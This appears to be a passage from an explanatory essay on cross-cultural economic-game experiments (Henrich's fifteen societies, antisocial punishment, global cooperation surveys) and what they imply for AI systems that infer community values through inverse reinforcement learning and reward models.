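The more the shopkeeper's neighbours differ from people elsewhere, the more an assistant can gain by learning from them. If people everywhere shared and cooperated to about the same degree, a general model could learn their habits once and advise everyone. Researchers who have run the same game in many societies have usually found clear differences between them, but the largest review of cooperation experiments found almost none.

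### Ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies

Until the mid-1990s, people seemed to play the ultimatum game in much the same way everywhere. Students in cities such as Pittsburgh, Jerusalem and Tokyo typically offered the other player between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and students tend to refuse about half of all offers as low as 20 percent. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found different behaviour among the Machiguenga, who grow crops in forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 percent on average and refused only one of 21 offers.

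A team of 12 field researchers then compared 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller analysis. Players never learned who their partners were. The stake was usually worth one or two days' wages, but in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera it was worth ten. The researcher there used tradable packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game wouldn't look like gambling.

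Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 58 percent in Lamalera, compared with about 44 percent in industrial societies. These are some of the results from the 2001 paper:

| Society | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camps) | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
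| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 58% | not comparable |

In Lamalera, the researcher replaced the real offers with invented ones that were mostly lower, so the refusals there don't show how people would have responded to their neighbours' offers. The 2005 paper slightly revised a few of the averages, lowering the Aché's from 51 to 48 percent, for example.

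People differed in what they refused as well as what they offered. Nearly half of the offers among the Tsimane were for 30 percent or less, and players accepted them all. The Hadza, who live by hunting and gathering, refused nine of the 21 offers of 20 percent or less. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as they refused offers below half, which is very unusual among students.

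Fear of refusal can lead players to make large offers in the ultimatum game, so the researchers estimated which offer would earn a player the most, given what others in the same society refused. Hadza players offered close to this amount. In about half of the societies with an estimate, players clearly offered more. Three societies also played the dictator game, in which nobody can refuse. The Orma gave 31 percent, the Tsimane 32 percent and the Hadza 20 percent. These shares were 60 to 86 percent as large as their offers in the ultimatum game.

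The researchers didn't run the games the same way everywhere. Some explained the rules to a whole group and others to one person at a time, and some went from house to house. But Henrich used the same instructions with three groups, and the average offer was 26 percent among the Machiguenga, 34 percent among Mapuche farmers in Chile and 48 percent among graduate students in Los Angeles. Differences in procedure can't easily explain a gap that large.

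### When the same offer means different things

The average offer across the 18 groups in the 2001 paper, which counts some societies as two groups, is about 39 percent, but only five of the groups had averages between 37 and 41 percent. If a developer built a bargaining agent that always offered 39 percent, the Machiguenga would probably find it generous, and people in Lamalera would probably find it stingy.

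The agent could also make mistakes in a society whose average offer it predicts correctly. The Tsimane and the Gnau made almost the same average offer, but the Tsimane refused no offers, while the Gnau refused 40 percent. An agent that had learned only how much people offer would predict the same response from both.

Henrich and colleagues think the Au and Gnau refused large offers because of what gifts mean in their villages. People who accept a gift, even an unwanted one, take on a strong obligation to repay it. The giver may choose when and how, and may ask for political support instead of goods. Until they repay it, they have lower standing than the giver. People therefore often turn down very large gifts, and may have refused offers of 60 percent from a stranger for the same reason. The researchers came to this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it, but it fits what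 anthropologists have described across Melanesia. If it is right, an AI that read every large offer as kindness would misunderstand both the offer and the refusal.

There is better evidence that the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya, brought a local custom into a game. They began calling the public goods game "the harambee game", after the *harambee*, a collection a village holds to build something like a school or a road. On average, they contributed 58 percent of their money. People expect richer households to give more in a real *harambee*, and richer players did contribute more in the game. Wealth didn't predict what the Orma offered in the ultimatum game, which they hadn't compared to a *harambee*. This suggests that richer players weren't simply more generous in general, though the public goods game had only 24 players, all of them men.

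The Hadza and the Aché both have a tradition of hunting and sharing meat. Hadza hunters share partly because they fear gossip and exclusion, and some wait outside camp until dark so they can sneak meat home. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find, and often claim to have caught nothing. The Hadza made low offers and refused many, while the Aché made high offers and refused none. A system given only the information that both peoples hunt and share meat would miss this difference.

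The Aché result may partly reflect how the researchers explained the game. They compared it to the way the Aché divide an animal's fat, to make sure players understood the rules. This could have reminded players of a situation in which they share generously, much as the word *osotua* reminded Maasai players of a particular kind of gift.

### How people make a living

Henrich and colleagues ranked each society on how much people gain by working with others outside their immediate family, and on market integration, or how much people rely on buying and selling. Average offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either, which explained part of the variation between societies. The Machiguenga ranked near the bottom on the first measure, because each household mostly provides for itself, and Lamalera ranked at the top, because hunting whales takes large crews.

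The 2001 paper reports that the two characteristics together explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers. The 2005 paper gives 47 percent, using a broader measure of market integration that also includes the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. The later figure also includes a correction for the number of characteristics in the analysis, so it is the more cautious of the two. The later analysis gives this formula:

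predicted average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × gains from cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

The Machiguenga score 1 for gains from cooperation and 4.5 for market integration, so the formula predicts an offer of 33.6 percent. Lamalera scores 7 and 9, which gives 51.6 percent. The formula ranks the two societies correctly, but its prediction is almost 8 points too high for the Machiguenga and more than 5 points too low for Lamalera, where the 2005 paper reports an average offer of 57 percent. A developer with no data from a community could use the formula for a first guess, though a poor one.

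The rankings are also subjective. The field researchers stood in a line and compared their societies with those of the people next to them, swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. They had already run the games, which could have influenced their rankings. And with so few societies, nobody can tell whether markets make people more generous towards strangers or whether people who are already generous towards strangers find it easier to build markets.

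The pattern across societies mostly disappeared among individuals within them. Wage workers made higher offers than their neighbours in only one of the seven groups with data, the Orma. Age, sex, schooling and relative wealth didn't predict offers across the sample. Group membership explained about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, close to the share of variation in altruism that Falk and colleagues found between countries. Most of the variation was among people in the same group, even though group averages ranged from 26 to 58 percent.

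### Neighbours who play differently

Some of the largest differences were between people who live side by side. In the Ecuadorian village of Conambo, where the Achuar and the Quichua interact and intermarry frequently, Achuar players offered 43 percent on average and Quichua players offered 25 percent. The researcher matched players from the two groups at random, so both faced the same risk of refusal. In Chile, Mapuche farmers contributed about a third of their money in a public goods game, while their non-Mapuche neighbours contributed 58 percent, although only 12 people from each group played.

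Offers also differed within societies. The best predictor of a Tsimane player's offer was the village they lived in, and its distance from the nearest market town made no difference. Hadza players in the largest camp offered 40 percent, compared with 27 percent in the smaller camps, even though families often move between camps.

In other places, a cultural boundary made no difference. The Au and Gnau can't understand each other's languages, but they played in the same unusual way. In Mongolia, Torguud and Kazakh herders made nearly identical offers despite their very different histories.

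An AI that adapts to communities would therefore need to learn which boundaries matter for each decision. Treating all Tsimane as one community would hide the differences between villages, while separating the Au from the Gnau would split the data in half for little benefit. Many of these groups were small, with 14 or 15 players on each side in Conambo, so some of the differences may be partly due to chance.

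### Punishing generous contributors

Students in industrial societies made similar offers in the ultimatum game, but their behaviour varied widely when they could punish one another. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a public goods game played by 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston and Melbourne to Riyadh and Muscat. The researchers recruited students of similar age and social class so that neither would explain the differences between cities.

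The same four people played ten rounds together, and each received 20 tokens per round. Every token a player put into the shared project earned 0.4 tokens for each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 tokens. If one player kept everything and the other three contributed everything, the free rider earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

In one version, players could then see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each token a player spent on punishment cost the target three. If the three contributors each spent 3 tokens punishing the free rider, they would finish the round with 21 tokens each and the free rider with 17, so free riding would no longer be profitable.

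Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, and the differences between cities might have been due to chance. But some students also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. The researchers call this antisocial punishment, and it was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat. In some cities, students punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders.

Revenge seems to be part of the reason for antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had punished them, but generous contributors were the obvious suspects. Players who were punished more in one round punished generous contributors more in the next. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation (people there are more willing to excuse things like tax evasion).

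Without punishment, average contributions across the cities ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens out of 20 (about 25 to 58 percent). With punishment, they ranged from 29 to 90 percent. In cities with little antisocial punishment, the threat of a fine led free riders to contribute more, but where antisocial punishment was common, it could cancel this increase entirely.

A savings club might ask an assistant whether to let its members fine one another. Advice based on the results from Boston could lead to resentment and retaliation in a club whose members behaved like the students in Muscat. The assistant would need to know how the members respond to fines, which a record of their contributions wouldn't show. And if it learned from everything members did, it might learn to penalise the most generous ones.

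### Almost no difference across 1,506 studies

*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) is the most serious challenge to the idea that cultures differ in cooperation. It combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies, using games such as the public goods game, in which strangers chose whether to cooperate at a cost to themselves. After adjusting for ten features of the studies that could affect the results, it found very little variation between societies.

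Sorting the societies into cultural groups explained none of the variation in cooperation. Societies further apart in culture, ancestry or language were hardly more different in how much their members cooperated. The researchers also tested 17 hypotheses they had set in advance about what makes some societies more cooperative, involving factors such as the rule of law, religion, trust and collectivism. None of these factors explained the differences. Within the United States, 514 studies across 41 states gave the same result.

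Spadaro and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have exaggerated how much modern societies differ in cooperation among strangers. If so, a developer would gain little by having an AI learn separate rules for this kind of cooperation in Germany and Japan, for example. The conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of sharing, because a game with a stranger doesn't involve the friends, relatives and gossip that influence sharing in everyday life.

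### Surveys that find differences between countries

Two large studies, one published shortly before this review and one after it, gave people in many countries the same decision to make and found that their choices differed by country.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 18,411 people recruited online. In each country, the sample matched the population in age, gender and income. Each participant had ten units of money and could give any number to a partner, who would receive twice that amount. The partner had the same choice. Participants gave 41 percent of their units on average, and country averages ranged from 34 percent in Japan to 49 percent in Bolivia. Countries that were further apart culturally tended to differ more in how much people gave.

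The study mainly tested whether people favour partners from their own country. They did in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. Differences between countries accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the size of this preference, going by the published standard deviations, and cultural distance didn't predict it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build AI on the values people share, because favouring compatriots is about as universal as anything in these experiments, but many people wouldn't want an AI to do it.

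*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest differences. The researchers added an experiment to the 2021/2022 Gallup World Poll, which gave them representative samples from 125 countries, totalling 50,339 people. Each participant chose between 100 dollars and 70 dollars, or amounts with the same buying power in local currency. If both the participant and an unknown partner from the same country chose the smaller amount, the researchers would donate 400 dollars to fight global warming.

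Worldwide, 69 percent of people chose to cooperate by taking the smaller amount. The share ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to more than 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. The standard deviation between countries was about 12 percentage points, four times what chance would produce. Of all possible pairs of countries, 63 percent differed significantly.

The differences were also related to culture. The researchers measured how far apart countries were in their answers to more than 100 questions from the World Values Survey. When this distance was one standard deviation larger, the gap in cooperation was 4.2 percentage points wider. Among migrants living in the same country, those with more distant ancestry also differed more in how often they cooperated. Because these migrants share the same laws and economy, the result suggests that some differences persist after people move.

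The experiment is an imperfect measure of cooperation in general. Some people may have turned down the smaller amount because they didn't care about global warming or didn't trust the charity. Cooperation was also higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between the share who cooperated and the logarithm of income per person. Giving up 30 dollars' worth of buying power is a greater sacrifice for someone poor, so poverty could explain some of the difference. Romano and colleagues tied the value of each unit to each country's average hourly wage, which may partly explain their smaller range, although most of their participants made hypothetical choices.

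In most countries, Andre and colleagues offered participants real payment, but only by lottery. They told participants that they would draw one country out of more than 100 and pay one in ten participants there. The draw included 114 countries, so each participant's chance of payment was less than one in a thousand, and people may have answered almost as though the choice were hypothetical. Romano and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payments in Brazil, India and Poland and found no significant difference in cooperation.

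The global surveys by Romano and colleagues and by Andre and colleagues both found more cooperation between strangers in countries with individualistic values, contrary to the common assumption that collectivist societies are more generous. Oliveira and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they predicted that Latino participants would share more onions, and the prediction held in their game. But a developer who assumed that people in collectivist societies are more generous to strangers would probably be wrong about many countries.

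### Why the studies disagree

The studies involved different people. According to Andre and colleagues, 85 percent of the studies in the review by Spadaro and colleagues used student samples, and 80 percent studied Western populations. That leaves roughly 300 studies for the rest of the world. Students are similar in age and education, so they may differ less across countries than the general populations do. But this similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the 16 cities differed significantly even when nobody could punish anyone.

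The societies differed too. Whale hunters in Lamalera and people who farm forest clearings in Peru live more differently from each other than people in any two industrial countries do. Average contributions in public goods games ranged from 22 percent among the Machiguenga to 65 percent among the Aché. Spadaro and colleagues' conclusion is about modern societies, so even if it is correct, it may not apply to a remote village.

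The differences between societies also depend on what a game allows players to do. In the basic public goods game, players only choose how much to contribute. In the ultimatum game, a player can refuse an unfair offer, and in the public goods game with punishment, players can take revenge. Herrmann and colleagues found much larger differences in contributions between societies once players could punish one another. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* points out that research on cooperation in these games covers only some of the ways people help others.

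Perhaps the most important difference is how the researchers made countries comparable. Spadaro and colleagues combined experiments that varied in group size, how participants were paid, and whether they could talk or punish. Suppose most experiments in one country let players talk before they decide, and most in another don't. If people in the first country cooperate more, either the talking or the culture could be responsible. Statistical adjustment can separate the two only if there are enough studies of each kind, and many countries have few, so real differences could go undetected.

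Andre and colleagues and Romano and colleagues avoided this problem by each using the same game in every country, but differences between countries in a single game may reflect how people respond to that game rather than how cooperative they are in general. Egypt had the lowest rate of cooperation in Andre and colleagues' climate donation survey, but in the study by Romano and colleagues, Egyptians gave 41 percent of their units, almost exactly the international average. Across the 42 countries in both studies, the results of one explained only about 9 percent of the variation in the other. Estimates from Spadaro and colleagues' review were unrelated to the results of either study.

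So the review and the two surveys could all be largely right. People in one country might not be consistently more or less cooperative than others across experiments, but still respond differently to a particular choice, such as whether to give up money for the climate. Similarly, richer Orma players gave more in the game that reminded them of a *harambee* but not in the ultimatum game. If cultures differ in this way, an AI would have to learn how people in a community understand each kind of situation, because a single number for their generosity wouldn't apply to all of them.

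Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as a large difference. In the survey of 125 countries, about 7 percent of the variation in people's choices was between countries, judging by the standard deviation of 12 points between countries and the overall rate of 69 percent. Knowing which country someone is from therefore helps very little in predicting what that person will do. But as with the two towns that voted on a fine, differences between countries can still matter to a whole community, such as a village that needs most of its members to pay for a well.

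Expectations may explain some of the remaining differences. In the survey by Andre and colleagues, people cooperated more in countries where they expected more of their compatriots to cooperate. *Homo cooperans* (2026), which reports on 101,123 people in the same number of countries, finds that people's choices depend on these expectations, on what they think people ought to do and on their own preferences. How much each matters varies by country, in ways related to history and culture. People around the world also underestimated how willing others were to cooperate, and correcting this mistake made them cooperate more. An assistant that told a village how many of its members were willing to pay for the well could therefore change the behaviour it was trying to learn.

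## Whether behaviour reveals values

A villager who pays towards a new well may care about her neighbours, expect them to return the favour, or fear what they will say if she refuses. An AI that records only the payment can't tell these motives apart. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (IRL), Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish between using IRL to reproduce someone's behaviour and using it to learn what they want. Any reward function that leads to the right actions is enough to reproduce behaviour, but an AI meant to learn a community's values and act on them in new situations needs the correct reward function.

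### Two reasons to share

Suppose that sharing costs a person 2 points and gives someone else 4, and that the other person may later repay the favour with 4. An altruist counts each point the other person gains as worth 0.6 of her own, and expects nothing back. An investor cares nothing for the other person, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance of repayment. Their net gains from sharing are the same:

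altruist: −2 + 0.6 × 4 = 0.4

investor: −2 + 0.6 × 4 = 0.4

The altruist and the investor both share. But if the other person is a traveller who will never come back, repayment is impossible. The altruist still gains 0.4 by sharing and does so, while the investor would lose 2, so she keeps her money.

Under the maximum-entropy model from the onion soup experiment, the altruist and the investor would each share about 60 times in 100 when repayment is possible. With travellers, the altruist would still share about 60 times in 100, but the investor only 12. An AI whose features left out repayment would infer that the investor cares about others as much as the altruist does, and would predict that she shares just as often with travellers.

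Two communities could differ in either respect. Where people have no bank or insurance, they may rely on gifts to get through a bad year, and so have good reason to expect repayment. If they moved to a city with both, they might share less without caring any less about others. Patience also affects sharing. Someone who is certain of repayment in a year, but values a point next year at 0.6 of a point today, also gains 0.4 by sharing. In the worldwide survey by Falk and colleagues, patience varied more between countries than altruism did.

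### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described how different rewards can explain the same behaviour, even if the AI knows how its environment works and the person always acts in the best way for her goals. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is better than any other. To rule out such solutions, they looked for rewards that make the person's behaviour much better than the alternatives. This gives the AI a way to choose a reward function, but it doesn't show that the person has those rewards in mind.

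Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which choices are best. Skalse and Abate describe exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the ranking of all possible courses of action. With unlimited data and a correct model of how the person makes noisy choices, the AI can recover this ranking.

But the ranking is guaranteed to be right only in the environment where the AI observed the person. If actions have different consequences elsewhere, two reward functions that produced the same ranking before may produce different ones, as with the altruist and the investor. Oliveira and colleagues' agents kept their different preferences for sharing in six new kitchens, but the theory does not guarantee in general that learned rewards will carry over. Restricting the rewards an AI can learn may help, and the 18 features in the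 soup game were one such restriction.

### When people make mistakes

Watching an ideally rational person in enough different environments would resolve the harmful ambiguity about their values. But real people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation may not help if the AI doesn't know what kinds of mistakes people make.

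They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes all her biases. They assume that the AI knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from watching her. They then prove that any reward function at all fits her behaviour when combined with some planner. If the shopkeeper gives her friend half the windfall, for example, an AI could explain it in several ways:

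- She wants her friend to be well and acts sensibly.
- She wants nothing, and would do the same whatever her goals were.
- Her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants her friend to suffer, and always chooses the worst way to achieve her goals.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Any explanation that fits her behaviour contains the information needed to produce that behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn the behaviour into one of the strange explanations, such as the one in which she wants nothing. The strange explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing both her goals and her planning also takes very little code, so the AI can't use simplicity to determine whether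 she loves her friend or hates him.

If an AI knows nothing about how a person plans, any decision it makes will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits that person's behaviour.

The argument holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones because it has to describe human biases in detail, but they offer this as a conjecture.

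People judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as a mistake, which people could not have learned from observation alone. They think an AI with a few good normative assumptions might be able to infer the rest from data.

Some of these assumptions may vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour, and other work in which basic intuitions about rationality varied. An AI might classify the shopkeeper's gift as a failure of self-control if it is built to assume that sensible people save, or her wish to invest as the lapse if it is built to assume that sensible people look after their friends. Developers may therefore have to know what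 a community considers a mistake before they infer its values from its behaviour.

### When the AI has the wrong model of people

Most IRL methods avoid the problem of unknown planning errors by assuming a particular model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate examined the three most common models. In the first, people always choose an action that is best for them. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. In the third, called maximum causal entropy, people seek reward while keeping their choices somewhat random.

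Skalse and Abate asked how far a person could depart from each model before an AI with unlimited data would learn the wrong rewards:

| Model the AI assumes | Errors it can tolerate and still learn which actions are best | Errors it can tolerate and still rank all courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the best action | None | Can't learn the full ranking even if the model is right |
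| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person chooses the best actions most often | Only a wrong estimate of how random the person is |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, though they are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong estimate of how random the person is |

Of the three, Boltzmann rationality allows for the most error, but it still assumes that a person's most common choice is their best one, and people often repeat the same mistake. If the shopkeeper usually lends to a persuasive cousin and regrets it, an AI that assumed Boltzmann rationality could conclude that she likes lending to him.

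None of the models could guarantee the right result if the AI was wrong about what actions lead to, or about how much less people value later rewards. An AI that wrongly assumes the investor expects no repayment is wrong about what a gift leads to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought that small errors of this kind would probably do little harm, because their test counted any difference in the best actions as a failure.

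The numerical difference between two reward functions can be a misleading measure of how wrong a learned one is. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a huge difference but changes no decision, and two functions with rewards very close to zero can be almost identical numerically yet lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore used a distance that is zero only when two functions rank all courses of action in the same way. They concluded that even a very slightly wrong model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

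These results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real people. A narrow task with obvious options, such as the soup game, is probably safer than most. Outside a game, an AI can also be wrong about which options people think they have. If a villager who has never heard of savings accounts gives her money away, an AI might wrongly infer that she decided against opening one. Skalse and Abate cite research in which this kind of mistake sometimes had catastrophic results.

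### One word that changed the game

The anthropologist Lee Cronk reports the Maasai trust game experiment, which used neutral and *osotua* instructions, in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (2007). *Osotua* literally means "umbilical cord" and describes a relationship in which partners help each other when one is in real need and show restraint in what they ask for.

The first players sent less money in the *osotua* games and expected less in return, and the second players sent less back. Cronk suggests that the word led players to think about need rather than investment, and a partner who needs nothing has no reason to receive a large gift.

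An AI that treated the amount sent as a measure of trust would conclude that people trust their *osotua* partners less than strangers, even though they turn to those partners in an emergency. The players' values probably didn't change between the two sets of instructions, but a record of the money they sent doesn't show which situation they thought they were in.

### From games to everyday life

People who give more in economic games may not be more generous in daily life, so the games may not reveal stable values. In *Collective Action in Action* (2008), Gurven and Winking compared how the Tsimane of Bolivia gave in several games with how they behaved in their villages, including how they shared food, visited others, provided beer and contributed to a feast. They found no robust correlation between the two, and suggested that the situation and its payoffs may matter more than a stable tendency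 to be generous.

In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in economic games with how the same people responded to real opportunities to help and what they reported about their past behaviour. Their choices in the games explained neither well.

Results for groups can be more encouraging. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators, people who contribute when others do, had healthier forests. Averaging over a group removes some of the noise in individual choices, and the game used to measure cooperation, in which players contribute to a common pool, resembles looking after a shared forest. Groups differ in many other ways, so the correlation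 can't show that cooperation caused the healthier forests.

These findings suggest that an AI could learn something about a community from a game that closely resembles the decision it has to advise on. Onion sharing bears little resemblance to a shopkeeper's windfall, and Oliveira and colleagues didn't check whether participants behaved elsewhere as they did in the game.

### Changing people's partners

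Supporters of learning from behaviour can reply that much of the ambiguity comes from watching people in only one situation. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose watching the same people with different partners. They separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. With two agents, the formula is:

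what an agent pursues = its own reward + altruism level × the other agent's reward

An altruism level of 0 means the agent is selfish, and 1 means it cares about the other agent as much as itself. A negative level means it wants the other agent to do badly. In larger groups, the formula uses the average reward of the other agents.

An AI that sees only one group can explain the same behaviour in many ways. If it overestimates a chef's altruism, a second mistake about what the chef wants for himself can cancel out the first. The same two mistakes would lead to a wrong prediction if the chef worked with a partner who had different goals. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an AI can work out each agent's altruism exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant, if it sees every agent in two groups that behave differently enough. This takes only one extra agent. For example, three chefs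 who work in pairs can form three pairs, with each chef in two of them.

The proof assumes that every agent responds well, though with some randomness, to what the others do. Villin and Dimitrakakis also developed a practical method that doesn't require such exact behaviour, and tested it on simulated agents in randomly generated games. In three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same total amount of data from only one, on a scale where random guessing would score 1. Another of their methods did fairly well with a single group in these games, but was less reliable with four players.

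They also built a kitchen based on Overcooked, the game that Oliveira and colleagues adapted. One simulated chef had the goal of delivering food, another of cooking it, and a third of doing both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile to their partners. After watching them, the AI replaced one chef, and the researchers set how altruistic the AI should be.

| What the AI learned from | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards | Error in the partner's results |
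|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| One pair, same method | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| One pair, an earlier method | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, making the AI more altruistic didn't help its partner, and sometimes made things worse, because the AI was wrong about what its partner wanted. An agent that has learned how much a community gives could make the same mistake if it hasn't learned what the recipients need.

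This is a good reply to the objection that behaviour never reveals motives, but it depends on strong assumptions. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know what their partners want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. People usually care more about a child or an *osotua* partner than about a stranger, so a change of partner may also change the altruism the AI is trying to measure. The chefs were also computer programs whose motives followed the researchers' formula, and no one has shown that the method works on people.

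### Combining behaviour with people's judgements

An AI could also ask people what their values mean before it watches what they do. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method. People first compare pairs of action sequences and rate how much better one serves a particular value, such as comfort, and the AI uses these ratings to learn a reward function for each value. It then watches someone's choices and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight that person gives each value.

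People's stated comparisons provide information that their choices don't. Someone who always picks the first of three options never shows which of the other two she prefers, but she can say which if asked.

Choosing a route by car shows how the weights work. Suppose a drive through the city scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for fuel use, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives speed twice as much weight as fuel, the totals are:

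city: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

Suppose a driver who cares more about speed than saving fuel takes the motorway, even though it is slower. An AI that looked only at this choice might infer that she cares more about saving fuel.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism (following good practice) against saving people even at great risk. The AI recovered the weight given to each value almost perfectly. For a firefighter who gave professionalism a weight of 0.2 and saving people 0.8, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800.

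The AI had more trouble inferring the values of simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The AI estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, yet it predicted the driver's best routes perfectly. Driving on faster roads in the simulation also tended to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who cared about the environment often took the same route.

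In many villages, the people someone cares about most are probably also the most likely to repay her. An AI could then predict her gifts very well while being wrong about whether she gives out of care or because she expects repayment. The mistake would appear only when she decided whether to give to a friend who could never repay her or a stranger who could.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value, and accept that this may not hold in multicultural societies. Fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take, or an equal division of the work. If the shopkeeper's two towns meant different things by fairness, developers could learn each town's meaning separately, but then equal weights on "fairness" wouldn't show that the towns had the same values.

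The tests were also easier than real life. The ratings came from the simulation's true rewards, and the AI learned the weights from the agents' complete decision rules. In practice, it would have only a sample of their choices, and people's ratings would be less consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values, and that hearing an argument can change their minds about which choice was rational.

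### Data that would separate values from circumstances

Developers would learn more from a few carefully varied choices than from a long record of the same one. These invented figures show how often people share in two towns, one full of altruists and the other full of investors, when the recipient always gains 4 points:

| Situation | Altruists' town | Investors' town |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing costs 2, repayment possible | 60% | 60% |
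| Sharing costs 2, repayment impossible | 60% | 12% |
| Sharing costs 1, repayment impossible | 80% | 27% |

If the AI saw only choices where repayment was possible, it would infer that the towns were the same. Removing the chance of repayment shows how much of the sharing depends on it. Reducing the number of points people give up by sharing shows how strongly they respond to a single point. The AI needs this information because people who chose almost at random would share about half the time, whatever they cared about.

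Other comparisons could isolate other motives. Jakiela and Ozier varied whether Kenyan villagers had to announce their investments, which showed the effect of being watched by neighbours and relatives. Offering repayment tomorrow to some people and in a year to others would measure patience. Researchers could also study people who move between the towns. A habit that disappears soon after a move probably depended on local circumstances. One that lasts is more likely to come from the person's values, though it could also reflect an old expectation they haven't yet revised.

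Researchers could fill some of the gaps by asking people how likely they thought repayment was, what they thought their neighbours expected, which options they had considered and whether they regretted the choice. They would then need to check their conclusions against decisions outside the experiment, such as whether to help with a harvest or lend money to a sick neighbour.

Even with all these data, values and circumstances would sometimes be hard to tell apart. If everyone in a town expects people to repay gifts, this expectation is a circumstance for each giver, but it is also a norm and so part of the town's culture. The shopkeeper's assistant would need to record the expectation separately from how much the shopkeeper cares about her friend, because if she moved to the other town, her neighbours' expectations would change, but how much she cares about her friend might not.

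## What is lost when everyone's data and ratings are pooled

Even if an AI could learn exactly what the people of one town care about, its developer would lose much of that information by pooling the town's ratings with everyone else's and fitting one reward function to all of them. How much is lost depends on how much the communities' answers differ.

### How a 62 percent majority becomes one answer for everyone

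A user asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. One possible reply is "decide for yourself" and another is "ask your family". In preference tuning, raters choose between such replies, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each reply a score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

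P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

gap = reward of A − reward of B

If the gap is 0, each answer has an even chance of winning, and if it is 2, the better one has an 88 percent chance. A developer who knows how often A wins, P, can calculate the gap as the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

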